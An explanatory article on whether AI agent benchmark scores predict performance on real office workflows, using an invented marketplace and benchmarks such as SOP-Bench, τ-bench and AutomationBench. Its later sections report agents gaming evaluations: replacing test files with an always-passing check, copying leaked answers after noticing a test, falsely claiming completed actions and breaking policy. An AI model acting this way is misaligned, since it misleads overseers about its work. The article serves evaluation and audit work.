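# How well AI agents' benchmark success predicts their performance in operational workflows

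## What a benchmark score is and what it is used to predict

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a customer database or a payment system. Companies use agents for office work that follows written rules, such as checking new business customers, answering support requests and reviewing accounts for fraud. They often use benchmarks to choose among agents and to judge whether any is good enough. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and the headline score is usually the share of tasks the agent gets right.

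Running a benchmark is much cheaper than trying an agent on real customers. In its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation. Roig (2025) argues in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* that popular benchmark scores lead companies to the wrong models. Roig works for a vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and was introducing its own benchmark, so had an interest in criticising the others. The criticism still raises a fair question about what a company can infer from a score, and the answer depends partly on how the test produces it.

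### One task from instruction to grade

Much routine office work follows standard operating procedures (SOPs). Each SOP is an organisation's written instructions for handling one kind of case, including what to check, in what order, and which decision follows from each finding. SOPs are convenient for building tests because each one ends in a definite decision.

Many online businesses pay a reward to anyone who brings in a new customer. Some people commit referral abuse, collecting the reward dishonestly by opening fake accounts or advertising with false claims. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) includes a procedure for catching them, and a task using it goes roughly as follows.

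The model works on the task through software that engineers call the harness, which gives it instructions and tools and controls when it stops. The harness first passes the model the SOP, the details of the account under review and a description of each tool. Under the SOP, the reviewer checks the account's address, email and website, then its links to accounts already under suspicion, then its traffic and transactions. A language model only produces text, so to look any of this up it writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values that the tool needs, for instance the account-investigation tool and an account number. The harness recognises the call, runs the matching program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or, once it has enough information, a final decision. The simpler of Nandi and colleagues' two harnesses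 allows at most ten rounds of this.

The grader is the logic that then scores the attempt. Here it can be a short program that compares the agent's decision with the answer the benchmark's makers recorded in advance. If the two match, the agent passes the task.

What a benchmark score means depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world (or of the test database) at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Some graders also check the steps the agent took. In a sample task from the same guide, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One grader checks that the refund went through and the support ticket is closed,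 another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund under a limit, and a separate language model judges whether the reply showed empathy.

The task success rate is the share of all test tasks whose final result matches the expected answer:

task success rate = tasks with the expected final result ÷ all tasks in the test

Tasks that the agent gave up on count as failures in the task success rate. Some benchmarks also report a completion rate, the share of tasks that the agent declared finished, rightly or wrongly. The completion rate can never be lower than the task success rate and may be much higher, so a buyer should check which one a vendor is quoting.

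A buyer should also check which harness the vendor used. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, advises treating every benchmark score as the result of a model and a harness together, because the same model may behave differently with different tools, retry rules, or ways of managing the text it reads. On one set of aircraft-inspection tasks, Claude 4 Opus succeeded 45% of the time in one of Nandi and colleagues' two harnesses and 97% of the time in the other. If a company puts a high-scoring model into its own harness, the benchmark score was measured on a different combination from the one the company is using.

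### An invented marketplace

Suppose that an online marketplace wants an agent to judge referral abuse (the marketplace and its figures are invented). It reviews 20,000 accounts a month, and the base rate of abuse, meaning the share of real cases that are abusive, is 2%. The agent it is considering passed 97% of 200 benchmark tasks on referral abuse. When a review finds abuse, the marketplace can respond with anything from a warning to closing the account.

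A score of 97% looks strong, and people at the marketplace might use it to make several predictions. They might predict the agent's *level* of performance, expecting it to be right about 97% of the time at work too. They might predict its *rank*, expecting a rival agent that scored lower on the same test to do the job worse. They might also conclude that the agent is *fit for a decision*, meaning good enough for the marketplace to let it warn users, or even close their accounts, on its own.

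### Why evidence for one prediction is not evidence for another

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a study in the philosophy of science, makes the general point that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A (M ∧ A → I). The same 97% can serve as M for all the marketplace's predictions, but each prediction needs its own assumptions, and evidence that one set holds may be irrelevant to the others.

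Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together enough for a benchmark score to predict an agent's level of performance. The model must be independent of the test data, so it cannot, for example, have trained on the answers. The test cases must be independent random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them for the average score to be stable. Even then, the score only predicts how the agent would do on more cases from that same population.

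NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guide to evaluation statistics, makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score. Even generalized accuracy covers only tasks like the benchmark's, and the accounts in the marketplace's review queue may not resemble those at all.

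A benchmark can correctly predict how programs will rank even when it doesn't predict how well they will perform. The clearest example in Freiesleben and Zezulka's paper is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. When another team rebuilt the test with new photographs, copying the original method of collection, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Someone could therefore have used ImageNet to pick the best program, but would have badly underestimated how many mistakes it would make on the new photographs.

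The level of scores can also be stable when the ranking is not. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest, entrants used 160 models to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, including their school grades. The best score for grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When researchers repeatedly redrew the test cases from the same data, the winner for grades changed more than half the time. It was fairly clear that every model predicted poorly, but their order depended partly on which teenagers were in the sample. Neither example involves agents, so they cannot show how often agents' levels or ranks carry over, but they do show that either can carry over without the other.

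A benchmark score is an even less direct measure of fitness for a decision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. The researchers then calculated what share of the answers a clinician would have to review for the agent and clinician together to reach a set standard of reliability, which was 76% in this comparison. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of answers right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach the standard, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%, presumably because GPT-5.4's mistakes were harder to pick out in advance.

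This is why Chatrath and colleagues hold that 80% accuracy alone doesn't establish whether an agent is ready for use. Readiness also depends on how easily people can find the 20% of cases it gets wrong. A mediocre agent whose errors are easy to find may be usable when a much better agent whose errors are hard to find is not.

The task success rate also leaves out how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the marketplace's agent wrongly warns one user and wrongly closes another's account. The benchmark would count two equal failures, although the second user has lost far more. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt conditions for turning a score into a decision from work on educational testing. The rule for acting on the score should reflect the real harms and benefits, treat different groups fairly, and do no wider damage compared with other rules. Results on 200 test tasks cannot show whether a rule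 meets these conditions. The marketplace's 97% could be accurate both on the test and at work, and the agent could still be unfit to close accounts.

### Construct, external and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a person's personality directly to check whether a personality test measured it correctly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recounts that psychologists developed formal methods for checking such tests, and that much of the vocabulary for discussing benchmarks comes from the same work.

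The central term is validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) follows the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which tie validity to a particular interpretation and use of a score. On this view, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what it is valid for. Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself, though Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible. For a buyer, the more practical question is which uses a benchmark is valid for.

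**Construct validity** is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example of a measure with poor construct validity. Mehta gave four models 50 software bugs to fix, with five attempts at each, and compared how often they submitted a fix with how often the fix passed the project's tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every attempt but repaired the bug on only 44% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a fix on 70% of attempts and repaired the bug on 50%. Submission rate is therefore a poor measure of the ability to fix bugs, and anyone relying on it would prefer the wrong one of these two models. Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because a measure can give consistent results without being valid. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix all five times and all five failed.

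**External validity** is whether a result holds in other settings. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would also solve textbook linear algebra problems in a different format. They consider this a reasonable inference because both kinds of problem use some of the same techniques. Inferring "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning" from the same result is a much bigger inference and needs much stronger evidence. For the marketplace, one might ask whether an agent that does well on tidy, complete account records does as well when half the fields are blank.

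**Predictive validity** is how closely results on a test match later results on the thing the test is meant to predict. An employer can check this for a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with how well the same people do their jobs a year later. For AI, the question in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) is whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Some researchers apply the idea only to rank. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' order on a benchmark and their order on cases outside it.

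The marketplace could check a prediction about an agent's level of performance by comparing its benchmark score with its accuracy on real accounts. Checking a prediction about rank would require scores and work results for several agents. Neither comparison would settle whether the agent should be allowed to close accounts, because that also depends on what happens to the people it misjudges. So far the marketplace has one agent and one score, which comes entirely from test tasks.

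## Check what tests built from operating procedures contain

The marketplace's 97% comes from 200 test cases, and how far it applies to real accounts depends partly on how those cases were created. SOP-Bench, the source of the referral-abuse example, is useful to examine because Nandi and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, describe each stage of its construction. The version they presented in August 2026 has 2,411 tasks based on 13 procedures, including registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft.

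### How SOP-Bench came together

Work on each procedure began with an expert in the field, who drafted the SOP from a real business process and outlined what a worker would have to check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a language model from 2024, then did most of the remaining work in stages, and experts checked the result of each one:

1. The model wrote a schema, which lists the fields in a case and the values that each field can take.
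2. It edited the expert's SOP to match the schema.
3. It generated the cases, with a correct final decision for each.
4. It described the tools that an agent could use and wrote the code to run them.

To make some of the procedures harder, the experts and the model then added irrelevant details, vague instructions, and tools that looked useful but weren't needed.

Nandi and colleagues worked out the result of every tool call in advance and stored it in the same table as the cases, so none of the tools connects to a live system. If an agent calls a tool to check a patient's insurance, for example, the tool finds the patient's row and returns the value in the insurance column.

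One of the invented patients in that table, John3 Dove, gets 6 points under the SOP: 1 for having smoked in the past, 3 for drinking heavily and 2 for never exercising. A patient who never smoked, drinks occasionally and exercises three or four times a week would get 1. The SOP doesn't state how many points make a patient high-risk, so a new employee would have to ask someone, but the agent can read in the table that John3's risk is high. The agent also has to check his insurance, prescription cover and pharmacy, and then report six results, including whether his registration succeeds, which in this case should be reported as a failure.

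Besides the completion rate and the task success rate, Nandi and colleagues define a conditional success rate, which ignores the tasks that the agent gave up on:

conditional success rate = tasks with the expected final result ÷ tasks that the agent declared finished

An agent that finished 50 of 100 tasks and got 45 of those right would have a conditional success rate of 90% and a task success rate of 45%. The two rates were nearly equal for Claude 4 Opus, the best model on average, because it declared at least 99% of tasks finished on every procedure.

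The procedures' origin is less clear. In the first version of the benchmark, from June 2025, Nandi and colleagues wrote that people supplied a one-line task and a brief outline, and the model wrote the SOP. The ten procedures in that version reappear in the 2026 paper with the same lengths and the same numbers of tasks and tools, so they may well be the same documents. A buyer who wants expert-written procedures should ask where each one came from.

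### What agents scored

Nandi and colleagues tested 11 models in two harnesses. One was the simpler harness already described. The other, ReAct, makes the model write out its reasoning before each call, allows up to 15 rounds instead of ten, and accepts a final answer only after the model has used at least one tool. The table shows the best result from any combination of model and harness on six of the procedures, and how Claude 4 Opus did in each harness.

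| Procedure | Best of all combinations | Claude 4 Opus, simpler harness | Claude 4 Opus, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient registration | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Aircraft inspection | 99% | 45% | 97% |
| Referral abuse, harder version | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Detecting faked web traffic | 86% | 79% | 60% |
| Flagging harmful content | 60% | 36% | 27% |
| Checking new business customers | 58% | 43% | 31% |

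The best scores on the 13 procedures range from 58% to 100%, so an average over all of them would be a poor guide to any one. (The paper's text gives the lowest as 57%, but its results table has 58%.) Neither harness is better on every procedure. Claude 4 Opus did far better with ReAct on aircraft inspection but 19 points worse with it on faked web traffic. It averaged 72.4% with ReAct and 68.2% without. (Parts of the text give the first average as 73.8%, but the table and abstract both have 72.4%.)

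SOP-Bench has an easier version of the referral-abuse procedure, with three tools and three possible outcomes, and a harder one, with six tools and seven outcomes. The average across the models and harnesses was 94% on the easier version and 84% on the harder one. If the marketplace's 200 tasks came from the easier version, its agent's 97% was only slightly better than average.

Newer models sometimes scored lower. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 63.3%, below Claude 4 Sonnet (68.7%) and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (65.4%). In the simpler harness, Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. Differences of two or three points may be partly due to chance, but they are a reason to retest an agent after changing its model.

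Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse when it had more tools than it needed. It succeeded on 37% of video-annotation tasks with only the six tools the job required, but on 20.8% when Nandi and colleagues added 20 irrelevant ones. A company that connects an agent to all of its internal software could see a similar drop, although this result comes from one model on one procedure.

All of these models are now more than a year old, so their scores show what affects performance better than they show what agents can do today. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four more recent models in July and August 2026, though not the strongest available. The best of them, Kimi K2.5, got about 88% of tasks right across 12 procedures. But they had first rewritten the procedures and left out two, including a warehouse procedure in which one tool contradicted the answer key in 41% of cases.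 They also found that the public download has 14 procedures and 2,163 tasks, which doesn't match the figures in the SOP-Bench paper, so two vendors quoting "SOP-Bench" scores may not have run the same test.

### How much the wording of a procedure changes the score

Schabert and Peters tested DeepSeek V3.2 on the original and the rewritten procedures, and its task success rate rose from 61% with the original to 83% with the rewritten ones. Their rewriting used the vocabulary of internet standards, in which "MUST" marks a requirement and "MAY" an option, but swapping in those words made almost no difference by itself. Naming the tool for each step, stating the threshold for each decision and spelling out what to do in unusual cases helped. Some of the 22-point gain may not carry over to other tasks, because Schabert and Peters corrected several of the rewritten procedures after trying them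 on the tasks they later used for the test.

They also tried releasing the rewritten procedure to the agent one step at a time, so that it couldn't skip ahead. This helped the smallest model but hurt all four models on the harder referral-abuse procedure, where later steps affect how to handle earlier ones. Kimi K2.5's score there fell from 96% to 85%, counting only correct answers where it had called at least half of the expected tools. If the marketplace released its procedure this way, it would need to test its agent again.

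SOPBench, a separate academic benchmark with almost the same name, simulates seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. In each one, the agent has to carry out requests that meet the rules and refuse those that don't. The grader checks both the sequence of tool calls and the final state of the database. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned the bank's rules into pseudo-code, which is laid out like a computer program but meant for a reader. Each type of request became a short routine listing the checks to make, with the tool to use and the evidence to report for each check.

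On 125 bank tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 70.4% with the official text to 86.4% with the pseudo-code. GPT-4o-mini gained 14 points, while Qwen3.7-Plus stayed at 85.6% and another Qwen model didn't change either. The wording therefore affected the models' ranking, since Qwen3.7-Plus beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 15 points with the official text but was slightly behind it with the pseudo-code.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved almost entirely by refusing more of the requests it should have refused (93.0%, up from 68.6%). The same content in ordinary prose scored 88.0%, so the code format wasn't essential. Adding the instructions for each check to the official text, without reorganising it, brought the model only to 76.8%. Having the rules, the checks and the evidence for each request together in one place seems to have helped most. Most companies couldn't copy the method directly, because Yu and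 colleagues' program relied on rules that SOPBench already stored in a machine-readable form.

Yu and colleagues then changed the harness to show the model only the part of the pseudo-code it was working on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 92.8%, ten points above the best official result on the same tasks, although the official results came from older models and a somewhat different set-up. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.2% to 48.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had an even larger gap, scoring 5.2% on the official leaderboard and 65.6% in Yu and colleagues' harness with the official text. The simulated user and the exact set of tasks also differed, but Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the harness.

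A buyer comparing two vendors' scores should therefore ask for the list of tools and the exact text of the procedure, as well as the model and the harness. If a vendor rewrote the procedure to get its score, the buyer will probably have to rewrite its own procedures just as carefully to get a similar result.

### What the construction removes

Turning a real procedure into a test that a program can grade requires simplifying it, and SOP-Bench leaves out several things that make office work hard.

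The model edits each SOP to match the schema and the experts correct the remaining inconsistencies, which removes most contradictory and outdated rules. The agent always receives only the SOP that applies. Staff at a real company may find last year's policy filed next to this year's, and an email from a manager that contradicts both.

Missing records are also rarer than in real work, because each tool reads from a table that the benchmark's makers filled in. Some cases include failed checks, but the makers planned those failures and recorded the right response. Schabert and Peters point out that real systems also time out, limit how many requests they accept and change the format of their data.

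SOP-Bench also removes much of the need for unwritten knowledge. In an example from Nandi and colleagues, an SOP written without the schema would tell staff to calculate a patient's smoking risk "using preferred methodology". With the schema, the SOP lists the possible answers: never, former or current smoker. The vaguer instruction is worse, but it is closer to what many employees receive, and they learn the preferred method from their colleagues. SOP-Bench does leave some gaps of this kind, such as how many points make a patient high-risk. DeepSeek V3.2 improved once Schabert and Peters had added thresholds and exceptions, which suggests that such gaps cause many failures.

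The test can't include cases with no agreed answer, because experts had to confirm that the logic of every case was unambiguous. For example, two experienced fraud reviewers might disagree about whether four accounts at one address belong to a family or to one person collecting rewards, so nobody could enter a correct decision for that case in the table.

Finally, the tools only return stored results, so the agent's actions have no side effects in other systems. At the marketplace, closing an account might cancel open orders, hold back a payment and send emails to buyers. SOP-Bench would check only whether closing the account was the right decision.

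### Newer tests that restore some of the difficulty

Other benchmarks restore some of these difficulties. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses real business data to create 397 cases from 23 scenarios. Some cases require a choice among many similar options, and others require the model to follow a long chain of conditions. Nearly all of the leading models struggled. They lost track of the procedure, made arithmetic mistakes, and had trouble with the way real conversations go. According to Nandi and colleagues, SOP-Maze has no tools, so it mainly tests whether a model understands a procedure, not whether it can carry one out.

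τ-bench added a live conversation. As Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) describe it in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a simulated user talks to the agent, which has to follow the organisation's policies while changing records in a database. In a later version, τ²-Bench, the user can also take actions, for example during a technical-support call. The newest version has banking tasks in which the agent must find the relevant rules and tools in a large collection of documents. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, note that each task still takes place within a single application.

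Shepard and Salimans's own test, built at the automation company Zapier, spreads each task across several of 47 simulated applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. Language models generated the tasks from patterns in real customers' workflows, and the two researchers made the easy ones harder. In one example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent has to record that Meridian Corp has agreed to a €120,000 deal and then notify the right team. The customer database holds three deals with nearly identical names. The spreadsheets contain old and current versions of both the exchange rates and the customer's category. The rule for choosing the team is in an email that the agent has to find.

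The grader inspects the final state of the applications and ignores the agent's reply. The agent has to pass every check, including checks that it didn't email the wrong teams. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97%. On the benchmark itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% and the best model in April 2026 scored 9.9%. By early December, the best scores ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations, so a score from the spring is badly out of date.

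The scoring rule also makes a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* is an independent run of the benchmark that gives credit for the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a rule. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best score of 48.6% in July, and by late November Gemini 4 Neon had reached 79.3%. The same model completed 94% of objectives when broken rules were ignored. Under Zapier's all-or-nothing rule, no model scored above 68% in any department. A buyer who saw only the 94% figure would expect far fewer failed tasks than one who saw Zapier's.

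CRM-Agent-Bench, from the software company Salesforce, emphasizes checks for side effects. Its 555 tasks cover work such as retail, travel and customer support, and each has its own list of checks, which may include records that the agent must not change. In one run, the agent's reply and tool calls passed their checks, but the run failed because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. The agent had processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Across 16 systems, scores ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. Overall rank was a poor guide to rank in individual departments. Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth overall but first in customer support, the hardest area for the systems as a group.

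*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in restoring the complications of real work. It bases 50 long tasks on procedures at a large payments company and gives the agent 789 documents, including rules that no longer apply and rules for similar products. Some information arrives only after a deadline has passed, so the agent has to decide whether to wait. Actions in one process can also use up money that another needs. Suppose an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that spends all $60 fails, even if a refund later restores the balance, because the grader checks the balance at every step where it changed.

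Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 64.0%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.3%. Zhao and colleagues also tested which difficulties mattered most for a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Giving it the right documents raised its success rate from 43.3% to 50.0%. Giving it all of the customer's information at the start raised the rate to 70.0%. This agent apparently had more trouble getting facts from the customer than finding the right rule. SOP-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can get facts from a customer, because it supplies the case details from the start.

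| Test | Difficulties it includes | What a pass requires | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP-Bench | Vague instructions, irrelevant tools | The expected decision | 58% to 100%, by procedure (models from 2025 or earlier) |
| SOPBench, bank tasks | Requests that the agent must refuse | Permitted actions and the right final database | 92.8% |
| AutomationBench | Outdated and lookalike records, rules hidden in emails | Every check on the final state | 43% to 68%, by department |
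| CRM-Agent-Bench | Simulated users, side effects | Every check on actions, replies and records | 83.6% |
| BizAgentBench | Outdated rules, late information, side effects | The goal, with no rule broken on the way | 64.0% |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the builders tested different models and graded them differently.

Even BizAgentBench leaves out cases with no agreed answer. Zhao and colleagues kept apparently conflicting rules only if their dates or scope settle which one applies. They also made sure the agent could find every fact it needed in the records or by asking the customer. Shepard and Salimans likewise accept only tasks whose result a program can check, although they allow some judgement if the agent records its decision, for instance by giving a sales lead a score.

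### Why builders keep the tests tidy

The builders can reasonably argue that nobody can grade an agent fairly without this control. If the experts disagree on an answer, marking an agent wrong doesn't measure its ability. If a live system goes down during one agent's test, that agent scores lower than its rival for a reason unrelated to its ability. Nandi and colleagues chose stored results so that every agent would face the same conditions, and they expect companies to swap in real systems when they deploy an agent. Shepard and Salimans report that repeated runs of their benchmark usually give scores within 1% of each other. Zhao and colleagues ran a complete solution to each of their 50 tasks to prove that success was possible, and ran deliberately faulty solutions to check that the grader caught them.

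This defence works well when a test is used to compare agents or find out why one fails. It doesn't help much when the test is used to predict how well an agent will perform at work, because companies still receive the cases that builders have to leave out. How much those cases matter depends on how common they are, which a company can find out from its own records.

Suppose that the marketplace's staff look through a random sample of last month's reviews. They set aside the few on which reviewers disagreed, since no decision there would count as right. Of the 400 that remain, 100 involved an outdated rule, a missing record, knowledge that isn't in the SOP or an effect on another system. If the agent is right on 97% of the other 300, and *a* is its accuracy on the difficult quarter, then:

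overall accuracy = 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × *a*

The agent's overall accuracy would be about 98% if it handled every difficult case correctly, 88% if it got 60% of them right, and 73% if it got them all wrong. On 20,000 accounts a month, 97% accuracy would mean 600 wrong decisions, compared with about 2,450 if the agent got 60% of the difficult cases right. We can't tell from the benchmark which of these scenarios is closest, because it has too few cases like the difficult ones to estimate *a*.

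## Check that a pass means the work was done

The marketplace's agent passed 194 of its 200 test tasks. Before asking whether it would do as well on real accounts, the marketplace should check that the agent actually did the work on those 194 tasks and failed the other six.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say a trustworthy score needs two kinds of validity. **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if the agent has the skill the test is meant to measure. **Outcome validity** means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent has completed the task. A referral-abuse task would lack task validity if the account record included a field marked "confirmed fraud", because the agent could copy the answer without investigating. It would lack outcome validity if the grader only searched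 the reply for the word "close", because "do not close this account" would then count as a decision to close it.

Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how openly a benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. The faults in WebArena, a test of using websites, raised scores by only 1.4% to 5.2%. But on SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could replace the test files with a check that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the programming.

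### An agent that does nothing

One of the faults was in τ-bench, where some simulated airline customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse. Refusing doesn't alter the database, so for many of these tasks the grader only checked that nothing had changed.

An agent that returns an empty reply also changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested one, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent using GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which copied all the data into its reply, passed 40% of the airline tasks, because a few tasks only required the reply to contain certain text.

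This makes scores on the airline tasks hard to interpret. An agent that scored 50% might have passed every task that an empty reply would pass and only about a fifth of the rest. The marketplace could have the same problem, because the right decision for most accounts is to take no action. If its harness records "no action" whenever the agent crashes, crashes on those accounts will count as passes.

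### How the common graders go wrong

Many graders compare the **final state of the database** with the expected state. This works however the agent words its reply, but it can miss how the agent got there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 review τ-bench conversations for misconduct such as breaking the policy, misquoting it, inventing data or claiming to have done something that the agent hadn't done. They then stopped counting successes that involved any violation. On the retail tasks, this changed the ranking:

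| Agent | Success rate from τ-bench's grader | Success rate without violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

GPT-5 flagged a violation in 27% to 78% of successes on the retail and airline tasks, depending on the agent. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes and agreed with GPT-5 about 94% of the time. That check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 was also judging its own work. The method also gives a misquoted fare rule the same weight as an unauthorised refund.

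*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-Bench broke at least one procedural rule. But one very common violation was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which may not harm anyone. Buyers should therefore ask which rules an agent broke, since how serious the violations are matters a lot.

Checks on the final state also depend on the simulated tools working properly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports success each time the agent asks it to change a patient's record, but by design never makes the change. The grader relies on the tool's message, so a pass only means that the agent sent the expected request.

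Other graders use **text matching**, which compares the reply with a stored answer or searches the reply for it. This can reject a correct answer because of its wording or accept a wrong one, for instance if the agent lists every possible answer or puts "not" in front of the right words.

When wording varies too much for text matching, benchmark makers often use a **model as judge**, a language model that checks the agent's work against written criteria. Zhu and colleagues describe a judge that failed at simple arithmetic. In a WebArena task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the expected answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge passed it.

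Model judges can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* (2026) tested the judge for 500 tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark. On 72 of them it gave different verdicts on identical input, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that had only been reworded. Ordinary grading programs aren't always more reliable. In the same audit, the programs for 27 of 82 tasks in another benchmark accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. One, for a gene-analysis task, didn't penalize false positives, so an agent could list extra genes without losing points.

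### How closely model judges agree with experts

For *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that diagnose industrial machinery, two experts rated 30 scenarios for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the official answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Patel and colleagues report agreement of only 0.61 with a model as judge. The experts rated the test scenarios rather than agents' work, so these figures are only indirect evidence about how well a model grades that work.

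*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) compared human scores with Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for work that agents had produced on tasks from real workplaces. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which runs from -1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), was 0.79 for text and -0.26 for visual work. There were only 24 cases of each kind, so neither number is precise.

In a larger comparison from the same benchmark, the judges Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.87 on visual work. Two judges can therefore agree with each other but not with people, so a vendor can't show that a score is right just by saying that several models confirmed it.

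Judges seem especially bad at noticing when an agent falsely claims to have finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five judges a mixture of real successes and false claims from τ²-Bench. Shown one of each, the best judge would have picked out the false claim about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to believe agents that ended confidently. All five models are now old, so current ones may do better, but a buyer should ask for evidence of that.

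When a program can check a fact, using one is usually safer than relying on a model judge. Patel and colleagues cite a rule-based checker that compares an agent's actions with a plan written by people. Measured against human labels on 450 runs, it had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The marketplace could use a program to check whether the agent looked up linked accounts, and save the model judge for questions such as whether a warning email is polite.

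### What the logs reveal

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects examples of problems that didn't show up in pass rates alone and that people found by reading agents' transcripts.

Some agents found the answers instead of working them out. Web-browsing agents came across the benchmark's data online, noted in their reasoning that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers. Coding agents looked through a project's history and found the fix they were supposed to write.

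Contamination, where test answers reach the model, can also happen during training. Anyone can download SOP-Bench, for example, so a newer model may have trained on its tasks. Logs rarely prove this, but a right answer is suspicious if the agent never looked up the facts it needed. New, unpublished tasks are a better test.

Private tests can leak too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that the answers to a company's test may end up in documents its agent can search, or that the company may reuse logs from old tests as training data. If the marketplace built its test from past reviews, it should make sure the agent can't read the reviewers' notes on those cases.

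**Limits on steps, tokens, time or memory.** An agent may fail because the harness stopped it before it finished. In one set of cybersecurity tests cited by Kirgis and colleagues, agents kept improving as they used more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), up to 50 million. In another, installing missing software raised the score by 10%. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examined tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a computer's command line, and warns that tight memory limits can make correct solutions fail. If the marketplace would give the agent more time or memory at work, it should rerun tasks that failed because of a limit, using the higher one, and otherwise count them as real failures.

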